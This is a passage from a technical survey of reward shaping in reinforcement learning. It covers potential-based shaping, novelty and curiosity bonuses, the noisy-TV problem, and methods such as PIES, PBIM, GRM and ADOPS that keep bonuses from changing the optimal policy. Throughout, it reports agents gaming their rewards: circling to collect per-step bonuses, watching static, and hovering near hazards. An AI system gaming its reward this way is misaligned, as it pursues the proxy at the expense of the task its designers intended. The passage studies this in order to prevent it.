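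Krakovna and colleagues describe a view that supports this. For someone developing learning algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole has done well, because the test is whether the algorithm can achieve the objective it was given. The loophole is a problem for whoever chose the objective. They add that choosing the objective well becomes more important as algorithms improve, since a stronger learner may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

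The separation also makes faults easier to diagnose. When a trained boat circles in a lagoon, the cause could be the base reward, the hints or the learning algorithm. If the hints have the potential form and the agent has reached the optimum, the designer can rule out the last two and examine the base reward. If the designer used a mixture of bonuses without that form, any of them could also be the cause.

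The reply defends the theorem successfully. It is less useful to a designer who cites the theorem as evidence that a reward is safe, because it depends on the designer having already written the task down separately from the hints. Eight of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed in detail used shaping. None of the eight described which part of its reward was the task and which was guidance, and none discussed policy invariance. The designer of such a reward has to decide what the task is before the theorem can apply.

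## Novelty and curiosity bonuses fall outside the theorem

Adding a reward that lacks the potential form can change the optimal behaviour, even when the base reward is right and the learner finds the exact optimum. Exploration bonuses, also called intrinsic, novelty or curiosity rewards, are a widely used example. They give the agent extra reward for reaching states that it has rarely visited or cannot yet predict. Designers use them when the base reward is too rare for random actions to find. Unlike a useful potential, which requires some idea of which states are promising, an exploration bonus requires no knowledge of the task.

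### How designers compute the bonuses

The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. The bonus is β/n(s) or β/√n(s), where β is a weight. With β = 0.5 and the square root, the agent gets 0.5 on its first visit to a state, 0.25 on its fourth and 0.05 on its hundredth.

Plain counts don't help when almost every observation is new, as with the images in a video game. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. A model estimates the probability ρ of an observation, and then its probability ρ' after one more sighting. The pseudo-count is

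N = ρ(1 − ρ') / (ρ' − ρ).

Seeing a familiar observation again barely changes the estimate, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count N is large. The bonus is β/√(N + 0.01).

Prediction-error bonuses, often called curiosity, use a model of what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a network f to predict the next observation x′ from the current observation x and the action a. The bonus is the squared error

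‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where φ converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. They present this as a case of surprisal, which is −log p for an outcome that the model gave probability p. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 has a surprisal of 4.6.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a bonus that needs no prediction of the future. A target network with random, permanently fixed weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce that list for the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's error,

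‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output has no meaning in itself and only gives the predictor something to learn, so that the predictor's error is small for observations like those already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. The researchers checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit was lower when it had trained on more examples.

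### Why these bonuses lack the potential form

A fixed potential gives each move between two states one fixed shaping reward, but a count bonus gives a different reward each time the same move is made, and a bonus based on a trained network's errors depends on everything the network has learned. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta et al., 2024) points out that almost none of these bonuses can be written as a function R(s, a, s') of a single transition, as the standard model requires. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang et al., 2025) adds that such a bonus often depends on the agent's entire training history.

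The guarantee can survive a potential that changes over time. If F = γΦ(s', t + 1) − Φ(s, t), the terms along a run still cancel in pairs. Novelty bonuses fall outside the guarantee because they do not cancel, even if the designer freezes them.

Suppose that each arrival in state s' earns a frozen bonus b(s'). This bonus has the potential form only if b(s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for every possible move from s to s'. Since the bonus does not depend on s, all states from which the agent can reach s' in one step must have the same potential. If the agent can always stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, all connected states must share a single potential c, and the bonus must be (γ − 1)c everywhere. In such an environment, a frozen novelty bonus can have the potential form only if it is the same in every state, in which case it does not reward novelty.

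A designer might try to avoid this by including the agent's whole history in the state. Any bonus can then be written as a discounted difference of potentials by starting with Φ₀ = 0 and setting the next potential to (Φₙ + bonus)/γ after each step. But the term left over after n steps, γⁿΦₙ, is the discounted sum of all the bonuses collected, which depends on the path. The 1999 proof relies on the leftover term vanishing, which it does not do here, so methods for converting bonuses into a safe form have to remove it.

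### A screen worth more than the goal

A small example shows how this changes the optimum. An agent starts in front of a screen that shows unpredictable images. It can stay and watch, or walk to a goal, where it receives a base reward of 1 on the fifth step and the episode ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the return from walking to the goal is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. Each step of watching earns a bonus b, and walking earns none.

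Watching forever returns b/(1 − 0.95) = 20b, which exceeds 0.815 once b is above about 0.041. Watching for a while and then leaving gives a weighted average of the two returns, so it never exceeds the larger one. A bonus above about 4.1 per cent of the goal reward is therefore enough to make the agent ignore the goal.

Potential-based shaping can also give 0.05 for each step of watching, but only if the potential at the screen is −1. If Φ is 0 everywhere else, the first step away from the screen earns 1, the same as the discounted total from watching forever, as in the earlier example of a state with a negative potential.

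| Return from the start (γ = 0.95) | Base reward | With a plain bonus of 0.05 for watching | With 0.05 for watching in potential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.815 | 0.815 | 1.815 |
| Watch forever | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A designer could keep the plain bonus b below the threshold above which staying is better than leaving, but that threshold is (1 − γ) times the return from leaving, so it depends on the task. If the goal were fifty steps away instead of five, the threshold would fall to about 0.004. Choosing a safe weight thus requires knowing how much return the base task offers from each state, which a designer who turns to an exploration bonus usually doesn't know.

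In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues varied the weight of a random-network bonus on DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On a 5-by-5 grid, agents succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time without a bonus and 100 per cent with a weight of 0.01, but only about 15 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and under 5 per cent with 0.5. On an 8-by-8 grid, no weight raised success above 1 per cent. An unsuitable weight can therefore prevent an agent from learning a task in the time it would need without the bonus. Because training lasted only 3,000 episodes, the results do not show whether the bonus changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning.

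### Noise, repetition and delay

The screen example combines three problems that have different causes and need different remedies.

Endless noise keeps the bonus high. Suppose a model predicts coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, however many it has seen. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues point out that with a perfect model, the expected surprisal of a transition equals its entropy, a measure of its randomness. An agent that maximises this bonus will therefore seek out the most random transitions it can find. A model that is too simple or lacks relevant information can have the same effect even in a world with no randomness. Replacing the screen with a still picture would remove the attraction for an agent with a good model.

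An agent can gain by repeating a rewarded event even if the event is predictable, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Rewarding each event only once prevents this.

Delayed termination can happen even if the bonus is the same everywhere. A constant bonus c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return in a task that never ends, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the task ends at the goal, reaching the goal stops the bonus. If every step in the screen example earned c, including the steps of the walk, finishing would forfeit all the bonuses from the sixth step onwards, worth 0.95⁵ × 20c, or about 15.5c, at the start. If c were above about 0.053, the agent would do better never to finish, even if it were already one step from the goal. Removing noise would not help, and the designer would have to add the forfeited amount to the reward on the final step, as the potential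 form does.

Burda and colleagues point out that in the Atari game Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score, without any reward for hitting bricks. Negative rewards would encourage the agent to end the episode as quickly as possible. To study curiosity separately from this effect, they removed the end-of-episode signal and let returns continue past the end of each episode. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents played each other at Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

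### Experiments with noisy televisions

Rewarding an agent for prediction errors can attract it to noise. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after the usual example of a television showing static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both prediction-error rewards and the discovery of this problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, long before researchers could test it on video games.

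In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested how a noisy television affects a curious agent. The agent had to cross a simulated maze of nine rooms to reach a goal that gave the only base reward. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while those with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed its channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The experiment is good evidence that noise can distract a curious agent, but weaker evidence that the agent will be trapped forever. That depends on the relative sizes of the bonus and the goal reward, as in the screen example.

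One of the two kinds of agent in this experiment used features that should have protected it from noise. The researchers obtained these features by training a network to infer which action had led from one observation to the next, so the features tend to leave out anything the agent cannot affect. This can filter out a television that changes by itself, but not one that the agent controls with a remote.

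The random-network bonus addresses noise differently, because its target always gives the same output for the same observation. In their paper on the method, Burda and colleagues compared it with a prediction-error bonus and with no bonus on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. In one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge, a player must get past deadly obstacles to reach rewards hundreds of steps apart. The game repeated the agent's last action at random steps, a standard setting that prevents agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

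| Average final score | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether a repeated action would carry it across, so the prediction error stayed high. This happened without the noisy television often used to demonstrate the problem. The agent scored far less than one with no bonus, but the same kind of bonus raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,712.

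Once the random-network agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably obtain, it often kept approaching danger. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so their bonus stays high. This behavior is closer to collecting a repeatable bonus than to seeking out endless noise.

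A fixed target does not stop an agent from being drawn to a noisy television either. Each image of static is new to the predictor, so the predictor's error can stay high even though the target is deterministic. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave agents a television that they could watch at any time and from anywhere. The noisy screen produced the highest random-network bonuses of all the states measured. With a modified bonus that rewarded surprises only if they were themselves new, agents watched less, but the screen still attracted them more than anything else.

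Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, examined how much of the reported progress was due to the bonuses. They added each of several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and tuned it on Montezuma's Revenge. All of them consistently reached 2,500 points, while an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions did poorly. The 2016 pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, matching the newer methods. Each bonus also did better than in its original paper, mostly because Rainbow is a stronger learner than those used before. The comparison left out other techniques that had contributed to the random-network agent's best scores. It still shows that a high score with a new bonus is weak evidence that the bonus helped unless the rest of the learner stays the same.

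A bonus can lead to good behaviour without policy invariance, but only if the environment happens to suit it. In the curiosity study, agents that never saw the game score still beat random play on 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to reward players for reaching new places, so novelty and score often go together. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

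### Milestones and bonuses that language models write

People also write bonuses for particular events, and they now ask language models to write them. These bonuses may reward a milestone once or reward something on every step, and how often they are given limits how much damage they can do.

For any bonus, let D be the largest difference between the discounted bonus totals of two policies. A policy that is optimal with the bonus has a base return at most D below the best possible. If the gap were larger, the policy's extra bonus could not make up for it, and the policy that is optimal under the base reward would have a higher total return. D is 0 for potential-based shaping and at most m for a milestone bonus of m given once. For a bonus of up to b on every step, D can be as large as b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ = 0.99.

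A one-off milestone bonus can still change the optimum. Suppose the agent in the screen example can make a two-step detour to pick up an object, for a single bonus of 0.2 on the second step. The detour delays the goal to the seventh step, which lowers its discounted value from 0.815 to 0.735. But the bonus adds 0.19, so the detour becomes optimal. The agent still reaches the goal and loses only 0.08 of base return, whereas a per-step bonus might keep it from ever reaching the goal.

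The model-written rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* show the difference in practice. Wang and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for several grid tasks. For DoorKey on an 8-by-8 grid, one function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent collected a high total reward by walking in circles, and solved the task only about 5 per cent of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an unending stream of such bonuses would be worth 2. (Episodes had a time limit, so the actual total was lower.)

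Another function gave one-off bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 per step for holding the key. After discounting, holding the key forever would be worth 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. In a trial run, agents succeeded 29 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the model the results and a list of common mistakes, and it removed the per-step bonus and added a bonus for reaching new parts of the grid. The success rate rose to 67 per cent, and to 99 per cent after further revisions. Each revision changed several things at once, so removing the per-step bonus may explain only part of the gain.

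Bonuses that aren't potential-based can still be very useful. On the same task, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without shaping and every time with hand-written bonuses whose sizes had been carefully tuned.

The researchers also tried a simple alarm for misleading bonuses, which flagged any reward function with a high average reward but a success rate below 20 per cent. It detected the pattern produced by walking in circles, but it also flagged functions that were helping agents make progress. On one task, removing the alarm raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, though in only three runs. Using the prompt to prevent misleading bonuses may be more reliable. Haiku's first attempts on the 8-by-8 grid averaged 58 per cent with a basic prompt and 79 per cent with one that described the interface in full, advised against repeated rewards and recommended one-off milestones.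 Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 91 and 99.5 per cent with the fuller prompt.

### Whether bonuses fade in time

In a small environment, an exploration bonus based on visit counts changes the optimum only temporarily. The bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with the environment, until only the base reward is left, but this can take a long time.

If the bonus for watching the screen is 0.5/√n on the nth visit, it stays above the threshold of 0.041 for about 150 visits. After that, an agent would leave whether it treats the current bonus as permanent or foresees the decline. An agent that foresees the decline compares the bonus for one more step of watching with the return it would lose by delaying the goal one step, which is 0.05 × 0.815, again about 0.041. By then, discounting has reduced the goal's contribution to the return from the start of the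 episode to less than 0.0004. The agent incurs this loss only once if the visit counts carry over between episodes, but in every episode if the designer resets them each time.

The wait grows quickly with the agent's horizon. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.95, the agent watches for about 2,700 visits, and with γ = 0.999, for about 250,000. If γ stays at 0.95 but the goal is fifty steps away, it watches for about 15,000 visits. Designers add exploration bonuses in just these conditions, when rewards are distant and horizons are long. A bonus of 0.5/n would fall below the original threshold after 12 visits, but it would encourage less exploration everywhere else.

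What the designer counts also affects how long the agent watches the screen. If the bonus depends on the image instead of the agent's location, and the screen shows 100 equally likely images, each count grows a hundred times more slowly, so the agent watches for roughly 15,000 steps instead of 150.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a related result for pseudo-counts. In its example, the agent sees one of four labels at each step. It can keep a changing display active, or make an inspection that gives real information but leaves almost nothing new to see afterwards. The bonus for a label is 1/√n, where the pseudo-count n is one more than the number of times the label has appeared. If the agent maximises its total bonus over at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection.

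Without discounting, seeing one label 64 times earns a total of about 14.6, while seeing four labels 16 times each earns about 26.7. Each label's bonus fades with repetition, but the agent still earns more from variety than from information. The bonus fails at exploration itself, since this example has no base reward for the agent to neglect.

The reply fails altogether for prediction errors on noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that some bonuses need not diminish because they mix two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of experience and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. Once a model has learned that a coin is fair, its squared prediction error of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric.

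Designers also have reasons to keep the bonus from fading. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of the random-network bonus as a serious drawback, because the agent then has nothing to guide its exploration. Burda and colleagues divided this bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns varied, to keep its scale consistent. If all the bonuses shrink together, the estimate shrinks too, so the division probably offsets some of the fading.

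Recent work has revived the older idea of rewarding improvement in a model's predictions instead of their error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests one such bonus, Learning Progress Monitoring, on tasks ranging from noisy images of digits to noisy Atari games. The paper reports that existing bonuses did worse with added randomness, while Learning Progress Monitoring performed well with and without it.

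An idealised version shows why. If each bonus is the drop in error since the last step, the undiscounted bonuses add up to the initial error minus the final error. Suppose a model of coin flips starts with an average squared error of 0.5 and ends at 0.25. The total bonus from the coin is then 0.25, however long the agent watches. If that coin replaced the screen, the bonus could exceed 0.041 on at most six steps, compared with about 150 for the count bonus. The total still depends on what the agent chooses to learn about, so even this bonus is not policy-invariant while learning continues.

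## Ways to make arbitrary bonuses preserve the optimum, and their costs

If a bonus is not potential-based, a designer can lower its weight until it no longer changes which policies are optimal, but the safe weight depends on the task. Since 2003, researchers have also tried to convert such bonuses, or to change how the agent uses them, so that the optimal policies under the base reward stay optimal. Their proofs rest on different assumptions, and one early proof was wrong.

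### Hints about actions

An ordinary potential rates states, so it cannot directly recommend one action over another. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe it, the shaping term becomes

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the next action. The sum telescopes as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), so

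Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

This subtraction differs between actions in the same state, so it can change which one has the highest value. Suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 4. The designer wants to recommend left, so gives it a potential of 3 and gives right 0. The shaped values are then 2 and 4, and an agent that picks the larger turns right. To correct this, the agent can add the potential back when choosing and pick the action with the largest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the values 5 and 4.

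Adding the potential back also lets it guide the learner's early choices. If every Q' starts at zero, the first ones depend only on Φ.

The method suits only agents that choose actions by comparing their values. Many current learners adjust a policy directly and have no obvious step at which to add Φ. The shaping reward also depends on the next action, which the standard form R(s, a, s') leaves out. The designer still has to express the advice as a potential.

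### A conversion with a flawed proof

People find it easier to give advice such as "1 point for moving right or down" than to write a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to learn the potential from the advice. Let H(s, a) be the reward that the adviser gives for an action. The shaping term should match it on average:

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a), so Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

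This is a Bellman equation for the reward −H, so the agent can learn Φ as a second value function while it learns Q. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ started at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back when choosing actions.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The original argument used the initial potential Φ₀, but the shaped values at time t differ from the base values by the current potential Φₜ. Starting the potential at zero therefore removes the need for a correction only at the first action.

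Once Φ has converged, it equals the negative of the expected total of future advice. Q − Φ is then the base return plus the advice total, so the conversion has reproduced what the agent would have maximised if the designer had added the unsafe bonus H directly to the reward.

The 2015 experiments used only good advice, so they did not expose the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and the adviser gave 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. Agents that added the current potential back found the optimal policy.

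With that correction, agents given advice that pointed towards the goal learned more slowly than agents given no advice. Positive advice drives Φ further below zero as learning goes on. The agent computes its shaping rewards from earlier, higher values of Φ but adds back the latest, lower one, so it undervalues the recommended actions.

### Keeping the advice apart and fading it out

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a simpler method, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the largest

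Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign is there because Φ is the value of −H. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and a learner that would converge to the optimum without advice can still do so.

This guarantee is weaker than the policy invariance of the 1999 theorem. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimum throughout training, whereas the advice in PIES can distort the agent's choices until it has faded, and the guarantee comes from the training that remains. Fading out a plain bonus would give much the same assurance.

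PIES agents recovered from the bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, they learned faster than unadvised agents on a 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a moving cart. But the fading schedule had to suit the advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C on the small grid and used the best, which was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good, so the bad advice lasted about five episodes and the good advice about fifty. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot set C this way.

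### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes and colleagues keep the bonus in the reward and subtract it again before the episode ends. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), was designed for novelty and curiosity bonuses. In an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀ to Fₙ₋₁ (writing n for N in the subscripts), the agent receives each bonus as usual until the last step. There it receives

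−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ)

instead of the last bonus. Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting, so the discounted total for the episode is zero.

For example, a three-step episode with γ = 1 might have bonuses of 1, 0 and 2. These add up to 3, so the correction subtracts 3 from the last bonus, and the agent receives 1, 0 and −1.

At the start, the agent has no incentive to collect bonuses, because the bonuses in every possible episode sum to zero. The same is true partway through. After the first step the agent has collected 1, and the rest of the episode will bring −1 whatever it does. If it found a bonus of 5 on the second step instead of 0, it would then receive −6. The bonuses still to come always sum to minus the amount already collected, and the agent's next action cannot change that. Forbes and colleagues' proof uses the same argument for any γ.

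The agent does have a temporary incentive to seek the bonus, because it takes time to learn about the correction. Early in training, it may have learned that entering a new room earns a bonus but not that the correction at the end of the episode cancels it. Forbes and colleagues present this delay as an advantage, but it also means that the bonus guides the agent only while the agent's value estimates are wrong.

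The proof requires that the bonus for a step not depend on later actions. Suppose the designer retroactively awards 1 for the first step only if the agent turns left on the second, and later deducts any amount awarded. The total for the episode is still zero, but at the second step, turning left leads to a deduction and turning right does not, so the agent has a reason to turn right. Visit counts and random-network errors meet the condition, but empowerment, a bonus for states from which the agent's actions have more influence on what happens next, does not.

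The learning method matters too, because the size of the correction depends on what the agent collected earlier, which the current state may not show. Suppose the example had another first action that earns no bonus but leads to the same second state. If the agent tries both first actions equally often, its bonus total from that state onwards averages −0.5. Many learners bootstrap, meaning they estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and their estimate for the next state. Such a learner would value the action with the bonus at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the one without it at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The difference is 1, the full original bonus. Learners avoid this if they use completed returns or keep a record of the bonuses collected.

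### How well PBIM worked on small grids

Most exploration bonuses are positive, so under PBIM the agent receives small gains and then one large penalty. Early in training, it may learn that states near the end of an episode, often including the goal, are bad. To prevent this, Forbes and colleagues also tested a normalised version that subtracts a running average from each bonus, so that the expected bonus is zero at every step.

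They compared the methods on the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid, with a bonus of α divided by the number of visits to a position within the episode. The count also depended on whether the agent held the key. Each table entry gives the training steps needed to converge, in millions, followed by the average episode length afterwards.

| | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
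| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Plain bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29; 37.1 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

Normalised PBIM did best in the two settings where the plain bonus interfered most with the task. In the first setting, the plain bonus led to faster convergence. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent in that setting learned that the bonus was worthless before it had fully solved the task.

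PBIM also has the same optimal policies with and without normalisation, but only normalised PBIM converged in every setting. Even the agents trained with normalised PBIM probably did not learn an optimal policy, because they took about 51 steps with γ = 0.995 and 36 with γ = 0.99, although the shortest routes do not depend on γ.

On a second task, a grid walk along the edge of a cliff, agents with a random-network bonus or unnormalised PBIM did not reach the goal, but agents with normalised PBIM matched those without a bonus. The agents stored one value for each position and action and learned by bootstrapping, so the proof about episode returns does not by itself explain the success of normalised PBIM. On a longer cliff, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more reward than those without a bonus, although none of the agents settled on a stable policy.

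### Choosing when to take it back

The correction need not wait for the last step. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in which the designer chooses when to subtract each bonus:

F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ,

where the sum runs over the steps i up to and including t. The matching function m(t, i) is the share of step i's bonus that the designer takes back on step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the designer may not take back a bonus before the agent receives it. As with PBIM, the original bonus must not depend on later actions.

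PBIM is the case in which the designer takes everything back on the last step. Another option is to subtract each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. For the three-step episode, the choices give these rewards:

| γ = 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Taken back at the end (PBIM) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
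| Taken back one step later | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken back at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correction with no delay preserves the optimum but cancels the bonus immediately. A longer delay gives the agent more time to follow the bonus, but discounting means the correction must be larger. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 requires a penalty of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

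Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimum in this way. On DoorKey and the cliff walk, some choices of m did better than both PBIM and the plain bonus. A designer can't use the theorem to find these choices, since all valid choices preserve the same optimum.

### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

GRM removes a bonus's influence on the return even when that influence is harmless. If the bonus were a copy of the base reward, it would double every return and leave the best policy unchanged, but GRM would still cancel it. Forbes and colleagues give this example in their paper on Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), a method that alters a bonus only where it would change which actions look good.

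ADOPS needs two critics, which are the parts of a learner that estimate future return. One estimates the base return and the other the bonus return. Let V(s) and Q(s, a) be the base values under the current policy, and let W(s) be the expected total of future bonuses. An action with bonus F that leads to s' has a combined value of Q(s, a) + F + γW(s'), while the policy's average combined value is V(s) + W(s). The gap between them is

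g = V(s) + W(s) − Q(s, a) − F − γW(s').

ADOPS then adds a correction F₂ to the bonus:

- If Q(s, a) < V(s), F₂ is the smaller of 0 and g − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- Otherwise, F₂ is the larger of 0 and g.

If an action is below average under the base reward but above average with bonuses included, the correction lowers its value to just below average. If an action is at least average under the base reward but below average with bonuses included, the correction raises its value to the average.

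Suppose a policy chooses action A a third of the time and action B otherwise. A has a base value of 4 and a bonus return of 3, while B has a base value of 5.5 and no bonus return. Under this policy, the average base value is V = 5 and the average bonus return is W = 1, for a total of 6. A's combined value is 7 and B's is 5.5, so the agent would learn to prefer A. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 1 from A and adds 0.5 to B, which puts B at 6 and A just below 6.

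B is ahead again, but its lead has shrunk from 1.5 under the base reward to ε, which was one ten-millionth in the experiments. Potential-based shaping would have kept the full lead. With ADOPS, a small error in the estimates could reverse a choice that the base reward makes clear. (The values change as the agent learns, so the lead need not stay this small.)

ADOPS works without episodes and allows bonuses that depend on later actions, but its proof assumes exact values for the current policy and a learner that converges only to stable policies, roughly those it would not abandon after trying a different action in one state. For estimated values, Forbes and colleagues also assume that the estimates converge with limited error. Critics are least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs to explore, so the researchers also tested ADOPES, a variant that multiplies F₂ by a weight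 that rises from 0 to 1. The agent starts with the plain bonus, and the rising weight gradually phases in the protection.

### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested all these conversions on Montezuma's Revenge by applying each one to the random-network bonus and comparing the final game scores with those of agents that received the plain bonus. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

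| Method | Runs | Score compared with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | No game reward at all |
| GRM, one-step delay | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| GRM, one-step delay, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES, half the bonus | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |

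PBIM failed because of discounting. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount for bonuses was 0.99. Taking back a first-step bonus of 1 at the end of such an episode requires a penalty of about 4 × 10¹⁹, and the researchers observed rewards of roughly that size. The agent almost immediately became certain of a single action, standing still. On DoorKey, where episodes lasted up to 640 steps, the penalty would be at most about 600 times the bonus.

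GRM did best with short delays, which keep the corrections small but also let the agent learn quickly that the bonus is worthless. PIES did well at first, but its scores dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. The version tested differed slightly from the method Behboudian and colleagues proposed, because it faded a bonus inside the reward instead of keeping the advice separate. The result still shows the risk of removing guidance on a fixed schedule when the agent may still need it.

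All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they improve on the plain bonus is much weaker. Only ADOPES did so significantly, and if the three versions are treated as three tests, a standard correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017. The plain bonus may also have been too large. Halving it made ADOPES learn faster, and Forbes and colleagues think PIES started well because its bonus was shrinking towards a better size. A plain bonus with a well-tuned weight would have been a stronger baseline.

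### Potentials over what the agent knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to PBIM for a different reason in *BAMDP Shaping*. They argue that a bonus for knowledge should not vanish when the episode ends, because what the agent has learned still has value. Their paper extends the 1999 theorem, which Russell co-authored, from the state of the world to the state of the agent's knowledge.

It does so with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and a prior gives the probability of each possible one. A BAMDP state consists of the physical state and the history h, which is everything the agent has observed so far. A BAMDP policy uses past experience to choose actions, so it is itself a learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest expected return over the agent's whole life, including what it earns while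 still learning.

The value of a BAMDP state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The value of information is what the agent's history adds to that worth. A long history of watching television static adds nothing if it doesn't help the agent earn more reward. Lidayan and colleagues explain many failures of exploration bonuses as a mismatch between the bonus and these values.

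A designer can shape behaviour with a potential φ over histories:

F = γφ(h') − φ(h),

where h' is the history one step later. For example, φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited. Designers who convert an existing bonus this way use the underlying measure of knowledge as the potential. That avoids the difficulty of the previous section, where a potential built up from the bonuses themselves grew too fast for its discounted value to vanish.

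#### The exact guarantee

Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping of this form always preserves the Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, and that no other form does so for every BAMDP. The result applies directly to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer learner trains a learning algorithm on many environments.

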